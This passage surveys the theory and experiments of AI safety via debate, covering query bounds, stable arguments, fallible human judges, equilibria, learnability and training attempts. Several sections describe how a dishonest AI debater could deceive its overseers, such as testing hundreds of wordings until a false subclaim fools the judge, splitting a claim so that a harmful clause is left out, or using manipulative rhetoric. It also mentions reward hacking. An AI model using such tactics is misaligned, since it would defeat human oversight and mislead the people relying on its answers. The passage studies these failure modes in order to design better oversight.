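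We can also combine the two savings. Bob compares Alice's last answer with his own prediction of what the human would say, and asks for a human verdict only if they differ, rather than after every debate. That verdict then decides the debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob makes 293 predictions and a human answers at most one question. This works because Bob's predictions are always right in the model.

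So the barrier at ρ^d mainly concerns how much work the models have to do. If human time is the only scarce resource and models can easily check billions of steps, a developer could ignore the barrier and use doubly-efficient debate. The barrier matters for arguments too long for any model to write out in full.

The proof also assumes that no question appears twice at the bottom of the tree. If all 99 subclaims of an AND depend only on whether the same dataset is sound, one query settles them all, although the fbs of the split is 99. Part of the proof still holds when questions repeat, and it shows that the number of queries must be at least proportional to the fbs of the whole tree, viewed as a function of its distinct questions. But the protocol doesn't use repeated questions to save queries, so the upper and lower bounds no longer match.

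Because the whole tree is a single function of the answers to its bottom questions, Alice also can't avoid the bound by regrouping those questions. However she arranges the 1,000 clauses of the contract, the conclusion depends on the same answers in the same way, so she needs different evidence. UK AISI asks for a theorem that would help her find it, similar to the threshold theorems of error correction, which show how to turn a computation that any fault could ruin into one that tolerates faults. Nobody can prove or refute such a theorem for arguments in natural language until someone defines which rewritings of an argument are allowed.

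### Using Alice's limits

Li and colleagues suggest that one way past the barrier might be to exploit the limits on what Alice can compute. Their proof lets a dishonest Alice follow any strategy. She must be able to answer as if the human were someone else, and a real Alice might not be able to keep that up.

For some oracles, limiting Alice's computing power can't help. The limit on single provers that Barbara and colleagues proved for random oracles holds even against cheaters with limited computing power. We can apply it to debate by merging an honest, polynomial-time Bob with the judge, as Li and colleagues do. For some computations, Bob and the judge together then need a number of queries proportional to the computation's length, however weak Alice is.

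A better protocol must therefore use something the debaters know that a random oracle doesn't provide, such as the primality test in the factoring example. The question is well-posed once we specify which strategies Alice can compute, whether Bob can question copies of her, and whose queries count. Li and colleagues leave these choices open in their suggestion.

Questioning copies of the prover has already let a judge check single-prover proofs with fewer queries. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let the judge question Alice repeatedly from a saved state, much as in cross-examination. For a computation that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong oracle answers, the judge makes about 1/ε queries, and the protocol needs neither a second debater nor cryptography. In an experiment with an image classifier as the oracle, the judge typically made about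 76 queries, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million queries.

This doesn't get past the barrier, because such a computation has an fbs of at most about 1/ε. Uniform sampling can also use more queries than necessary. In the tree with 66 of 99 papers in favor at every split, a lie requires at least 17³ = 4,913 false answers at the bottom, about 0.5 percent of the total. A judge who samples uniformly needs about 200 queries on average to find one, while Bob needs about 59 because he never looks into a paper that Alice says doesn't support her.

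### Giving up the black box

The other way past the barrier is to assume something about the oracle. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judgment.

A more modest assumption is that the expert signs each answer. Alice then can't pretend to face a different expert, because she would have to forge the signatures on the changed answers. In Goldwasser and Kalai's version, which is secure if the learning with errors problem is hard, she can also extend her proof after each step of a long task without keeping the whole history. Signatures are enough to get past the barrier, but they don't reduce the human judgment needed, since the expert has to sign all 970,299 answers. The low-degree oracles of Chen and colleagues also get past the barrier, but a human expert is not a low-degree oracle.

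We would like to find a true property of human judgment that rules out some of the sensitive sets. For each set, the lower bound relies on a second human who differs from the first on exactly the questions in that set. If no such person could exist, we can leave the set out of the linear program, and the fbs may fall. Suppose the 1,000 clauses of a contract come in 20 groups of 50 with nearly identical wording, and any reviewer who approves one clause in a group approves them all. Two reviewers can then differ only on whole groups, so the fbs drops from 1,000 to 20, and Bob has to look at about 20 clauses.

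How many queries a checker needs is a well-posed question for any precisely defined class of possible judges. Nobody has yet proposed a class that is both narrow enough to help and wide enough to include real reviewers. In the contract example, one could begin by giving the same reviewers several clauses from each group and seeing how often their verdicts differ.

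## Judges who make mistakes

Most of the theorems so far treat the human's answer as correct by definition. If reviewers would approve a clause that cheats the tenant, the clause is fair under that definition, and a debate that accepts it has reached the correct answer.

In a comment on debate, Irving separates two questions that this convention hides. Both concern an exhaustive version of debate that follows every branch and puts every question at the bottom to a person. The first is whether this version would be safe, even with small changes to its answers. The second is whether training by debate gives us something close to it. If people are systematically biased, the exhaustive version may already be unsafe, and a protocol that reaches the same verdict with less work doesn't help.

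### What the theorems assume about the human

Gate-checking, prover-estimator debate and the worst-case protocol of Li and colleagues all assume that a question has one fixed answer. Suppose instead that a reviewer is right 95 percent of the time and judges a question afresh each time it comes up. In the worst-case protocol, an honest Alice had to win 293 debates in a row. Her chance of doing so with this reviewer is about 1 in 3 million. If nine such reviewers vote on each question, the chance of even one wrong verdict in the 293 debates drops to just under 1 percent, but this requires 2,637 human answers.

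The vote works only if the nine reviewers err independently. The theorem about doubly-efficient debate with random answers, which drops the fixed function, needs independence too. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives a formula for what happens otherwise. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ (not the stability bound here), the variance of the panel's average error is

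ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.1, 101 judges average out errors only as well as nine independent ones, and no panel, however large, does better than ten. Measured correlations for AI judges are far higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of small Qwen3 models on one benchmark, so an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent judges. In *SLMJury*, the best three-model panel beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points. Neither result measures the correlation among human reviewers.

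The models also assume that debaters can predict what the human would say. Bad predictions can make an honest debater lose. Accurate predictions are also dangerous, though the fixed-function model obscures this. A debater who knows the truth and can predict every human answer also knows every question that people get wrong.

Recursive debate, prover-estimator debate and the worst-case protocol also assume that the last subclaim is easy enough for a person to judge. Experiments give some reason to doubt this. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest AI judge chose the wrong side. Eleven of these failures came from the judge's own errors in logic, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. Human judges fail in similar ways. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where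 people judged debates about a story they couldn't read in full, 29 percent of the wrong verdicts involved a dishonest debater who appealed to the judge's false intuition. In 25 percent, the judge had stopped the debate after one round.

Someone has to check that a claim has been split validly. The worst-case protocol relies on its rule for splitting claims, and doubly-efficient debate starts from a program that people already trust. Suppose Alice splits "this contract is fair to the tenant" into ten claims about rent, notice and repairs. All ten are true, but none covers the clause that lets the landlord keep the deposit for any reason. Bob loses because he has no false subclaim to pick.

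The debate rules could require Alice to add an eleventh subclaim, "these ten cover everything that matters", which Bob can dispute like any other. This makes the argument only slightly less stable. In the vote with 66 of 99 papers in favor, adding such a claim raises the fractional block sensitivity from 3.9 to 4.9. But the whole argument now depends on the claim about coverage, and if the human judges that claim wrongly, no amount of other evidence can correct the mistake.

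### Three kinds of error

What a protocol can do about human mistakes depends on where they fall.

| Kind of error | Example | What theory offers |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A reviewer misreads one clause in 20, never predictably | Theorems for independent errors |
| Arbitrary errors on a limited set of questions | People misjudge an unknown 0.5 percent of questions | Guarantees for robust arguments; a protocol for debaters with unlimited computing power |
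| Systematic bias that a debater can seek out | People approve whatever sounds like careful legal drafting | An open problem, with no general theorem |

A debater can turn the second kind of error into the third by searching for a wording that fools the judge. Suppose people misjudge whether a clause is fair for 1 percent of the possible wordings of the question. They would be right 99 percent of the time if the wording were random, but Alice chooses it. If she can phrase her false subclaim in 300 ways, and each phrasing has an independent 1 percent chance of fooling people, the chance that at least one works is 95 percent. If people misjudge only 0.1 percent of wordings, she needs 3,000 phrasings for the same chance. A language model can write that many and test them against its own predictions of human answers. Bob may know that the judge is about to make a mistake, but he cannot correct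 it afterward because the judge's answer ends the debate.

Stable arguments make this harder, because Alice needs many human mistakes. In the three-level argument with 66 of 99 papers in favor at every split, a false claim requires at least 4,913 false answers at the bottom. Suppose people would wrongly accept 1,000 of those. Bob's chance of catching Alice in a single debate falls from about 1 in 59 to 1 in 73, and a few more debates can make up for the drop. If people would wrongly accept all 4,913, he has no chance of catching her. Scattered mistakes are therefore much less dangerous than one bias that affects a whole type of question, such as a tendency to trust any study with a large sample.

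### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a protocol for the case where people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, but nobody knows which. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions from μ as unreliable. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

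If the human's real mistakes cover at most an ε-fraction of questions, Bob can mark and correct them. A dishonest Bob can use the same power to spoil good answers, so Alice needs an argument that holds whichever ε-fraction of questions he marks. According to the post, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has such an argument. The outcome is less clear when the debaters are limited to small circuits, because Bob can then mark only sets of questions that a small circuit can describe.

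The main difficulty is choosing μ. If μ is the distribution of questions that people normally face, we might trust people on 99 percent of them, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into the remaining 1 percent. μ could instead be the distribution of questions that debates end in, which a developer can observe by running the trained debaters. But it is much harder to believe that people get 99 percent of those questions right, since Alice has helped to choose them.

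A reader of the post pointed out that a broad distribution also gives Bob too much power. If μ covers a million legal questions and ε is 1 percent, Bob can mark 10,000 of them. If the contract under debate raises only 1,000 questions, he can mark them all and defeat Alice however fair the contract is. The reader's own example used an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite every answer that mattered.

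Bob also can't write out a classifier that covers every possible question. The post therefore borrows from cross-examination and uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier. The protocol asks Cliff one question at a time and resets him after each answer, so he can't adapt to the debate. It also tests him on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't mark too many. Cliff must have worked out a policy for the whole debate before it starts, which may be very hard. The post suggests building the policy up as the debate proceeds, but gives no method.

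Another reader asked how to measure ε without reliable answers to compare against. One reply was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often they overturn the ordinary reviewers. This measures only mistakes that the larger teams don't share. A second reply was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. This gives the most cautious protocol that still works, but it provides no evidence that human mistakes stay within the limit.

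The question of whether an efficient version exists is well-posed once μ, ε and the debaters' computing power are fixed. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, lists the related problem of finding a version of prover-estimator debate in which Bob can block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

### A judge with limited patience

A judge who understands every statement can still reach a wrong verdict after hearing too few of them. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, isolate this problem in a model called feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is what value some function f of those features takes. Both debaters know the world, and each proposes an answer. They then take turns truthfully revealing features, N each. The judge starts with the correct probabilities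 for all possible worlds, updates on what the debaters reveal, and computes the expected value of f. The debater whose answer is closer to this value wins.

If f depends on at most N features, optimal play leads to the true answer, since either debater can reveal every relevant feature. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can reach its maximum. Suppose a contract has 20 clauses, all of them fair, and each debater can reveal ten. The judge starts with even odds on each clause. The honest debater reveals ten fair clauses, and her opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge now puts the chance that all 20 are fair at only 1 in 1,024.

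Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They also describe questions that lead to unstable debates, in which each new fact can reverse the conclusion. If the question is whether an even number of clauses are unfair, and the judge thinks unfair clauses are rare, each unfair clause revealed moves the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. A third kind of difficult question allows distracting evidence, which uses up time. If a debater points to an alarming penalty in clause 12, the opponent has to spend a turn showing that clause 40 cancels it. With enough such distractions, the honest debater never gets to the main argument.

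The model also has favorable cases, such as when the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. Their effects on the judge's belief then add up when that belief is written as the logarithm of the odds, so each debater presents the strongest evidence for their side, and the order of speaking makes no difference. For debates in general, Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the order of speaking changes the payoffs much. If it does, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

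They leave biased judges to future work but suggest modeling bias as wrong starting probabilities. In the contract example, suppose the judge starts out 99 percent sure that each clause is fair, instead of 50 percent. With ten clauses still unseen, this judge is 90 percent sure that the contract is fair, even if one of those ten is unfair. If there is time to reveal all 20 clauses, a judge with either starting belief reaches the right answer. Longer debates can therefore correct a wrong starting belief in this model, but they don't help a judge who misunderstands the clauses.

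### When the human carries out the check

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) models a person who reviews a claim by a single AI system, with no second debater. Unlike the debate theorems, the model defines the truth independently of human judgment, so the person can make a mistake when checking the claim.

Their example is a conference schedule that the AI system says has no conflicts. The organizer repeatedly picks a requirement at random, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap", and compares the entries with the original records. Two numbers describe each check:

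- q is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
- c is a lower bound on the chance that the person does the check correctly.

A false claim then passes the check, as the person actually carries it out, with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI system answers. If the claim is true, the system always answers adequately, and there is time for enough checks, the person accepts with probability at least c raised to the power of the number of checks.

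Suppose a correct check exposes a false claim at least a quarter of the time, so q is 0.75, and we want δ to be 5 percent. If people do 99 percent of checks correctly, they need 11 passes, and a true claim gets through at least 89 percent of the time. If they do 90 percent correctly, they need 12 passes, but the guarantee for a true claim falls to 28 percent. Less reliable checking barely changes the number of checks needed to keep false claims out, but it can greatly weaken the guarantee that true claims get through. Smaller checks may help if they are easier to do correctly, an effect Zhang and colleagues also model.

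The theorem doesn't require people's mistakes to be independent, but c has to hold after every possible history and for every answer the AI system might give. If the system can find an explanation that always leads people to misread the records, c is 0 and q̄ is 1, so passing a check provides no evidence. For the schedule, fixed records and random selection give the system little opportunity to persuade people. For the question "is this clause fair?", someone would have to establish a value of c that holds against a system trained to persuade. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues don't provide one, because they used a second language model in place of a person.

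### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether debate helps people who start out wrong. The experiment used pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic. The study covered 507 human decisions.

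Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison condition, where a single AI system argued for an assigned answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. If people in the debate group had learned nothing and guessed, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent, so part of the increase may not reflect better judgment.

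Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when small groups voted, with more weight given to confident members. People's errors in this task were evidently independent enough for voting to help. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent (not a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Larger panels of AI judges did no better than panels of three. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the results concern average cases, not the worst claims a debater could find.

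Training depends on whether the judge gives right answers a higher reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the proposer. For the other two pairs, debate made no significant difference.

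Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's statements. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without verifying it. This matters for the assumption that the last subclaim is easy, because naming a specific input on which a program fails settles nothing if the judge doesn't work through it. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they treat these conditions for debate's success as a hypothesis.

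They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where the models learned from the verdicts, an extra rebuttal by Alice did help when the judge was weak. Training with a weak judge and the extra rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training with a stronger judge and no rebuttal.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing systematic bias in judges. AI systems debated who was guilty in four detective stories, and the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to anchor the reader early, add length, use jargon or commit logical fallacies. Across 369 participants, this shifted verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1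 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others.

Liu and colleagues rewrote the manipulated side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon, which is how debate is supposed to counter such tricks. The study shows that the tricks influence people, but not that they would still work after a reply. It may also overstate how well typical tricks work, since the researchers kept only dialogues that had shifted at least one AI judge.

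Participants were also right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Such a gap would be a warning sign under the test that Kovařík and Carey propose. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the gap could have arisen because two of the four stories were easier than the other two.

None of these experiments tests the theorems' protocols. The judges read a short debate or a critique and decided the whole question, whereas in the theorems the judge decides one small subclaim at the end of a long argument. A closer test would let a debater search for subclaims that people misjudge, let the opponent answer, and measure how often the false side still wins. It would also have to control for what the judges already know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier positive results on simple oversight protocols in *Confirmation Bias*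 (2026) and found that they were probably due in part to people knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Questions that stay hard after splitting

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect problems even with careful judges. It argues that AI safety research is full of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AI systems trained to satisfy reviewers will make mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. People may also be unable to evaluate some of the systems' arguments.

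Splitting a fuzzy question may not remove the fuzziness. Suppose Alice claims that a safety test on a small model also predicts how a larger one will behave. She can split this into claims about the models' training, their abilities and the test itself. One of these will probably be that the two models are similar in the ways that matter, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original claim.

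The best reply is that debate doesn't have to settle every dispute. Under the theorem for random answers, Alice can state what share of experts would agree, so she doesn't have to claim they are unanimous. She can also look for an argument whose conclusion holds whichever side of the dispute is right. If she can't find one, the developer doesn't have to accept her unsupported answer, though that may mean losing a useful one. Irving, a coauthor of the paper, suggests in his comment that protocols might be able to tolerate some classes of systematic error.

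This reply works only if the experts' mistakes don't all point the same way. Suppose Alice cites three tests, each of which favors her claim by odds of 4 to 1. A judge who starts at even odds and treats the tests as independent ends up at 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent. But if all three tests share one benchmark and would go wrong together, the odds should stay near 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that debate and similar protocols may fail on fuzzy tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Bob can object that the tests aren't independent, but a person then has to judge how much they overlap, and that question may be as fuzzy as the original one.

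## From a winning strategy to a trained debater

Developers would use debate to train models, but the theorems so far establish little about training. They show that honesty wins, which can mean four different things. It can mean that a winning honest strategy exists, or that such a strategy also takes little enough computation to run. It can mean that honest play is an equilibrium, so neither debater gains by switching to another strategy. It can also mean that training produces debaters who play this way.

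| Protocol | Where an honest strategy wins | Cost of honest play | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with unlimited computing power | Every question in PSPACE | Can be exponential | Dominant strategies |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Every question with a full transcript | About one run of the program | Dominant strategies, if expert answers are fixed |
| Prover-estimator debate | On average, for questions with stable arguments | Bob needs more computation than Alice | Stackelberg |
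| Worst-case protocol of Li and colleagues | Every question with a stable argument | About ρ^d debates | Dominant strategies |

The table has no column for training because none of these theorems proves that training finds the honest strategy.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

A dominant strategy is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other side does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and plays the best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that does best against those replies.

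Suppose an argument has two parts, and Alice can lie in either one. Bob wins a debate if he attacks the false part, and Alice has to win ten debates in a row. The table shows her chance of winning all ten.

| | Bob always attacks part 1 | Bob always attacks part 2 | Bob picks at random each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice lies in part 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Alice lies in part 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |

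If Bob could use only the first two strategies, his best choice would depend on which lie Alice tells. If Alice is the leader, she then does best to commit to honesty, since Bob would see any lie and attack it. But if Bob always attacks part 1, Alice does just as well by lying in part 2 as by being honest.

Picking at random solves this problem because Bob no longer needs to know anything about Alice. It isn't quite a dominant strategy, since a Bob who knows where the lie is can lower her chance from 0.001 to 0. The protocol of Li and colleagues works the same way. In a single debate, a Bob who knows the flaw does much better than one who samples, but after enough debates the difference almost disappears.

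In prover-estimator debate, Alice must commit to her strategy before Bob chooses his. An honest Alice with a stable argument can do this because she does well against any Bob. The proof fixes Alice's strategy before constructing Bob's probabilities, which only have to withstand that strategy.

### What each equilibrium asks of training

With dominant strategies, each debater has a fixed target, so Bob doesn't have to relearn his strategy whenever Alice changes hers. Li and colleagues write that training for such an equilibrium is "much more stable and tractable" in practice, though they report no experiment. Alice still needs a competent opponent, because if Bob always attacks part 1, she has no reason to prefer honesty to lying in part 2.

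A Stackelberg equilibrium requires Bob to reply as well as he can to Alice's strategy. If she finds a new way to exploit his probabilities, training rewards her for it until he adapts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. They also suggest that a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because the payoff falls below a known threshold when she lacks stable arguments that she can support. This test works only if Bob is close to his best reply. If he is poorly trained, Alice's payoff may be high just because she has found a lie he can't counter.

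The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate also requires extremely precise training. If the stability bound is ρ = 4, the depth is 6, and we want Alice to be right on more than 95 percent of questions, the theorem requires her to have stable arguments that she can fully support on all but about one question in 1.6 million. It also requires both debaters to come within 0.0000006 of their best possible payoffs, on a scale where the stake in the last round is 1.

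Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal appears after about ρ^d debates, or 4,096 in this example. Picking subclaims at random would take 47 billion debates with 60 subclaims per split. But if the payoffs also fluctuate for other reasons by about as much as the last stake, averaging out that noise takes on the order of 4,096² debates, or about 17 million.

### Average guarantees

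The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions, so it holds only for the mix of questions used in training. Suppose Alice is wrong on 5 percent of the training questions, including every question about tenants' deposits. If half of users' questions are about deposits, she could be wrong half the time.

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers each question separately, so a different mix of questions doesn't weaken it. But the guarantee depends on Bob following the prescribed strategy, and a trained Bob may have learned to follow it only on common types of questions.

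In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. However, the protocol by Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, provides a guarantee for every question with the same kind of stable argument.

### Learning what the judge accepts

The theorems in the table let the debaters query human judgment as an oracle, so they never have to learn what the judge would say. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and treats debate as online learning, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and theorists count its mistakes.

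In each round, a question arrives, Alice proposes a yes-or-no answer, and she and Bob argue for a fixed number of turns. They then hear the judge's verdict but never learn the correct answer. They know which class of judges the judge comes from, but not which judge they face. For each judge in the class, the correct answer to a question is the one that Alice can defend whatever Bob replies.

The definition of a good strategy for Bob matters. Suppose he tries to minimize his losses in the worst case. The worst case is that Alice is always right and argues perfectly, so Bob loses every round whatever he does. By this standard, all his strategies are equally good, including one that always supports Alice. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which, with probability 1/4, a Bob who meets this standard lets Alice win with a wrong answer forever.

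One proposal is to minimize Bob's regret, which counts only his losses in rounds where Alice's answer and arguments left him a chance of winning. The number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, and in the same example Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. A Bob who learns from his actual wins and losses already has much the same incentive, because his choices don't affect unavoidable losses.

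### Opponents and partners

Even with regret as the goal, Lechner and colleagues find a case where opposed debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. The debaters don't know the answer to one special question, but the judge always decides it correctly, whatever they say. The answer to every other question is "no", and both debaters know this, but Alice can be sure of winning only if she correctly guesses which of two arguments the judge will accept. Debaters who share the goal of avoiding mistakes make at most one, because they learn the answer to the special question from the judge's first verdict on it.

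Now suppose the debaters are opponents. If every question is new and ordinary, Alice expects to lose half the rounds however she plays, so her worst-case regret over T rounds is T/2. If she tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up, her worst-case regret is still T/2, so her strategy is optimal by this standard. But if the special question comes up in every round, she never learns and makes T/2 mistakes on average.

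Lechner and colleagues describe learning as impossible for the opposed debaters in this example, which is more than their proof establishes. An Alice who remembers the verdict on the special question makes at most one mistake, yet has the same worst-case regret as one who forgets it. Alice loses every time she gets that question wrong, so ordinary training would push her to remember. Learning seems impossible because she is judged only by her worst case, not because she is competing.

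Training cooperating debaters has been suggested as a potentially promising alternative. The cooperating debaters in this model already have the goal of being correct. But a developer can't reward debaters for avoiding mistakes without knowing the correct answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them.

### How many mistakes a few wrong verdicts can cause

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues determine exactly how many mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes in the worst case. Imagine an adversary who chooses the questions and the verdicts. The verdicts only have to fit some judge in the class. A debate tree specifies the adversary's next move for everything the debaters might say, and each path q through the tree is one possible history. Let H_q contain every set of correct answers that still fits the verdicts on q, and let m(h, q) be the number of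 mistakes on q if h is the set of correct answers. The debate learning dimension is

DLdim = max over trees of (min over paths q of (max over h in H_q of m(h, q))).

The debaters choose the path by what they say, and the adversary can wait until the end to decide which judge was the real one. The best deterministic strategy makes at most DLdim mistakes, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

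For example, suppose the same question comes up in every round, and there are 400 possible arguments for "yes". Either exactly one of them convinces the judge, and the answer is "yes", or none does, and the answer is "no". Cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round, so trying all 400 takes 200 rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" in the meantime, they make 100 mistakes. The dimension of this class is 100.

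If the judge can give up to ten wrong verdicts, and all of them reject the convincing argument, the debaters have to try each argument 11 times before they can rule it out. This takes 2,200 rounds and leads to 1,100 mistakes if they keep alternating. Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy does fundamentally better, because for every dimension d there is a class of judges for which k wrong verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes. They also give a randomized strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average for any class of dimension d.

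In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each round. If k of these answers are wrong, the learner can keep its mistakes to about

k + O(√(kL) + L),

where L is the Littlestone dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. In the long run, its error rate comes down to the rate of wrong answers. In the example with 400 arguments, a learner who saw the answers could follow the majority so far and make only about 20 mistakes, even if the first ten answers were wrong. Debaters do worse because most verdicts tell them almost nothing, and the wrong ones hide the few that would have told them the answer.

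Real mistakes may be less targeted, but mistakes at random times can still do harm. In another example, the judge gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever the debaters say. Otherwise, the judge gives the right verdict after three of the four possible exchanges of arguments, and the debaters can't know in advance which three. The verdict is then right exactly half the time, so the debaters learn nothing from it.

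How much these results matter in practice depends on the dimension of the relevant class of judges, which nobody has measured. Pretraining already gives a model a lot of information about what convinces people, so the class of judges that further training has to cover may be narrow.

### Do AI systems know more, or compute more?

Lechner and colleagues think AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from learning facts that people haven't. They argue from a version of the extended Church–Turing thesis that allows for quantum computers. If the thesis holds, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP). When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein structures, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

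The argument also relies on the unproven belief that computers can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently, and it rules out only an exponential advantage. A model that checks a billion steps while a person checks a hundred has a large advantage, which is consistent with the thesis. Doubly-efficient debate is designed for this situation.

The claim is more convincing for Christiano's example of a translation model that may have no short argument for its translations. But the online-learning model doesn't cover this case either. Its debaters learn which arguments the judge accepts, and the judge's standard determines the correct answer. The debaters therefore never know a fact about the world that the judge's standard leaves out.

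### Learning to play very large games

Two other papers study how debaters could reach an equilibrium: *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025). According to Lechner and colleagues, both treat debate as a repeated game with a fixed table of payoffs. This table would be too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arguments of 100 words.

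The debaters instead use an optimization oracle, which searches the table for them. It can find, for example, the best reply to a given mix of opposing arguments. Both papers give no-regret strategies that are efficient with access to this oracle. Over time, a player using such a strategy does about as well per round as the best fixed strategy would have done. If both players use no-regret strategies in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

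This result is about the average over all rounds, but a developer would normally deploy the latest model. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players can keep switching between moves forever, even if each move makes up a third of their play on average.

The oracle is also a strong assumption. In the factoring debate, Bob's best reply to Alice's split is to pick the range that contains the factor, so an oracle that finds best replies would have to factor the number. Obfuscated arguments rely on this difficulty. Lechner and colleagues add that both papers assume the equilibrium answer is correct and that the debaters don't have to learn how the judge decides. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, the judge is an AI system that chooses when to end the debate and then gives a probability for each answer.

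### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate and presented the results at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The debates were about multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Alice and Bob started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They judged each final claim by majority vote over several checks.

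Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim in each. Bob was trained to minimize his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Alice was trained by reinforcement learning once every five iterations, in line with the advice to update Bob more often.

Neither debater clearly improved. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and his Brier score fluctuated throughout. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her outputs stayed close to the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve steadily, and the larger one needed four days and 200 gigabytes of GPU memory for 120 iterations.

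A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version shows more basic problems. Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Bob gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though he could read the passage.

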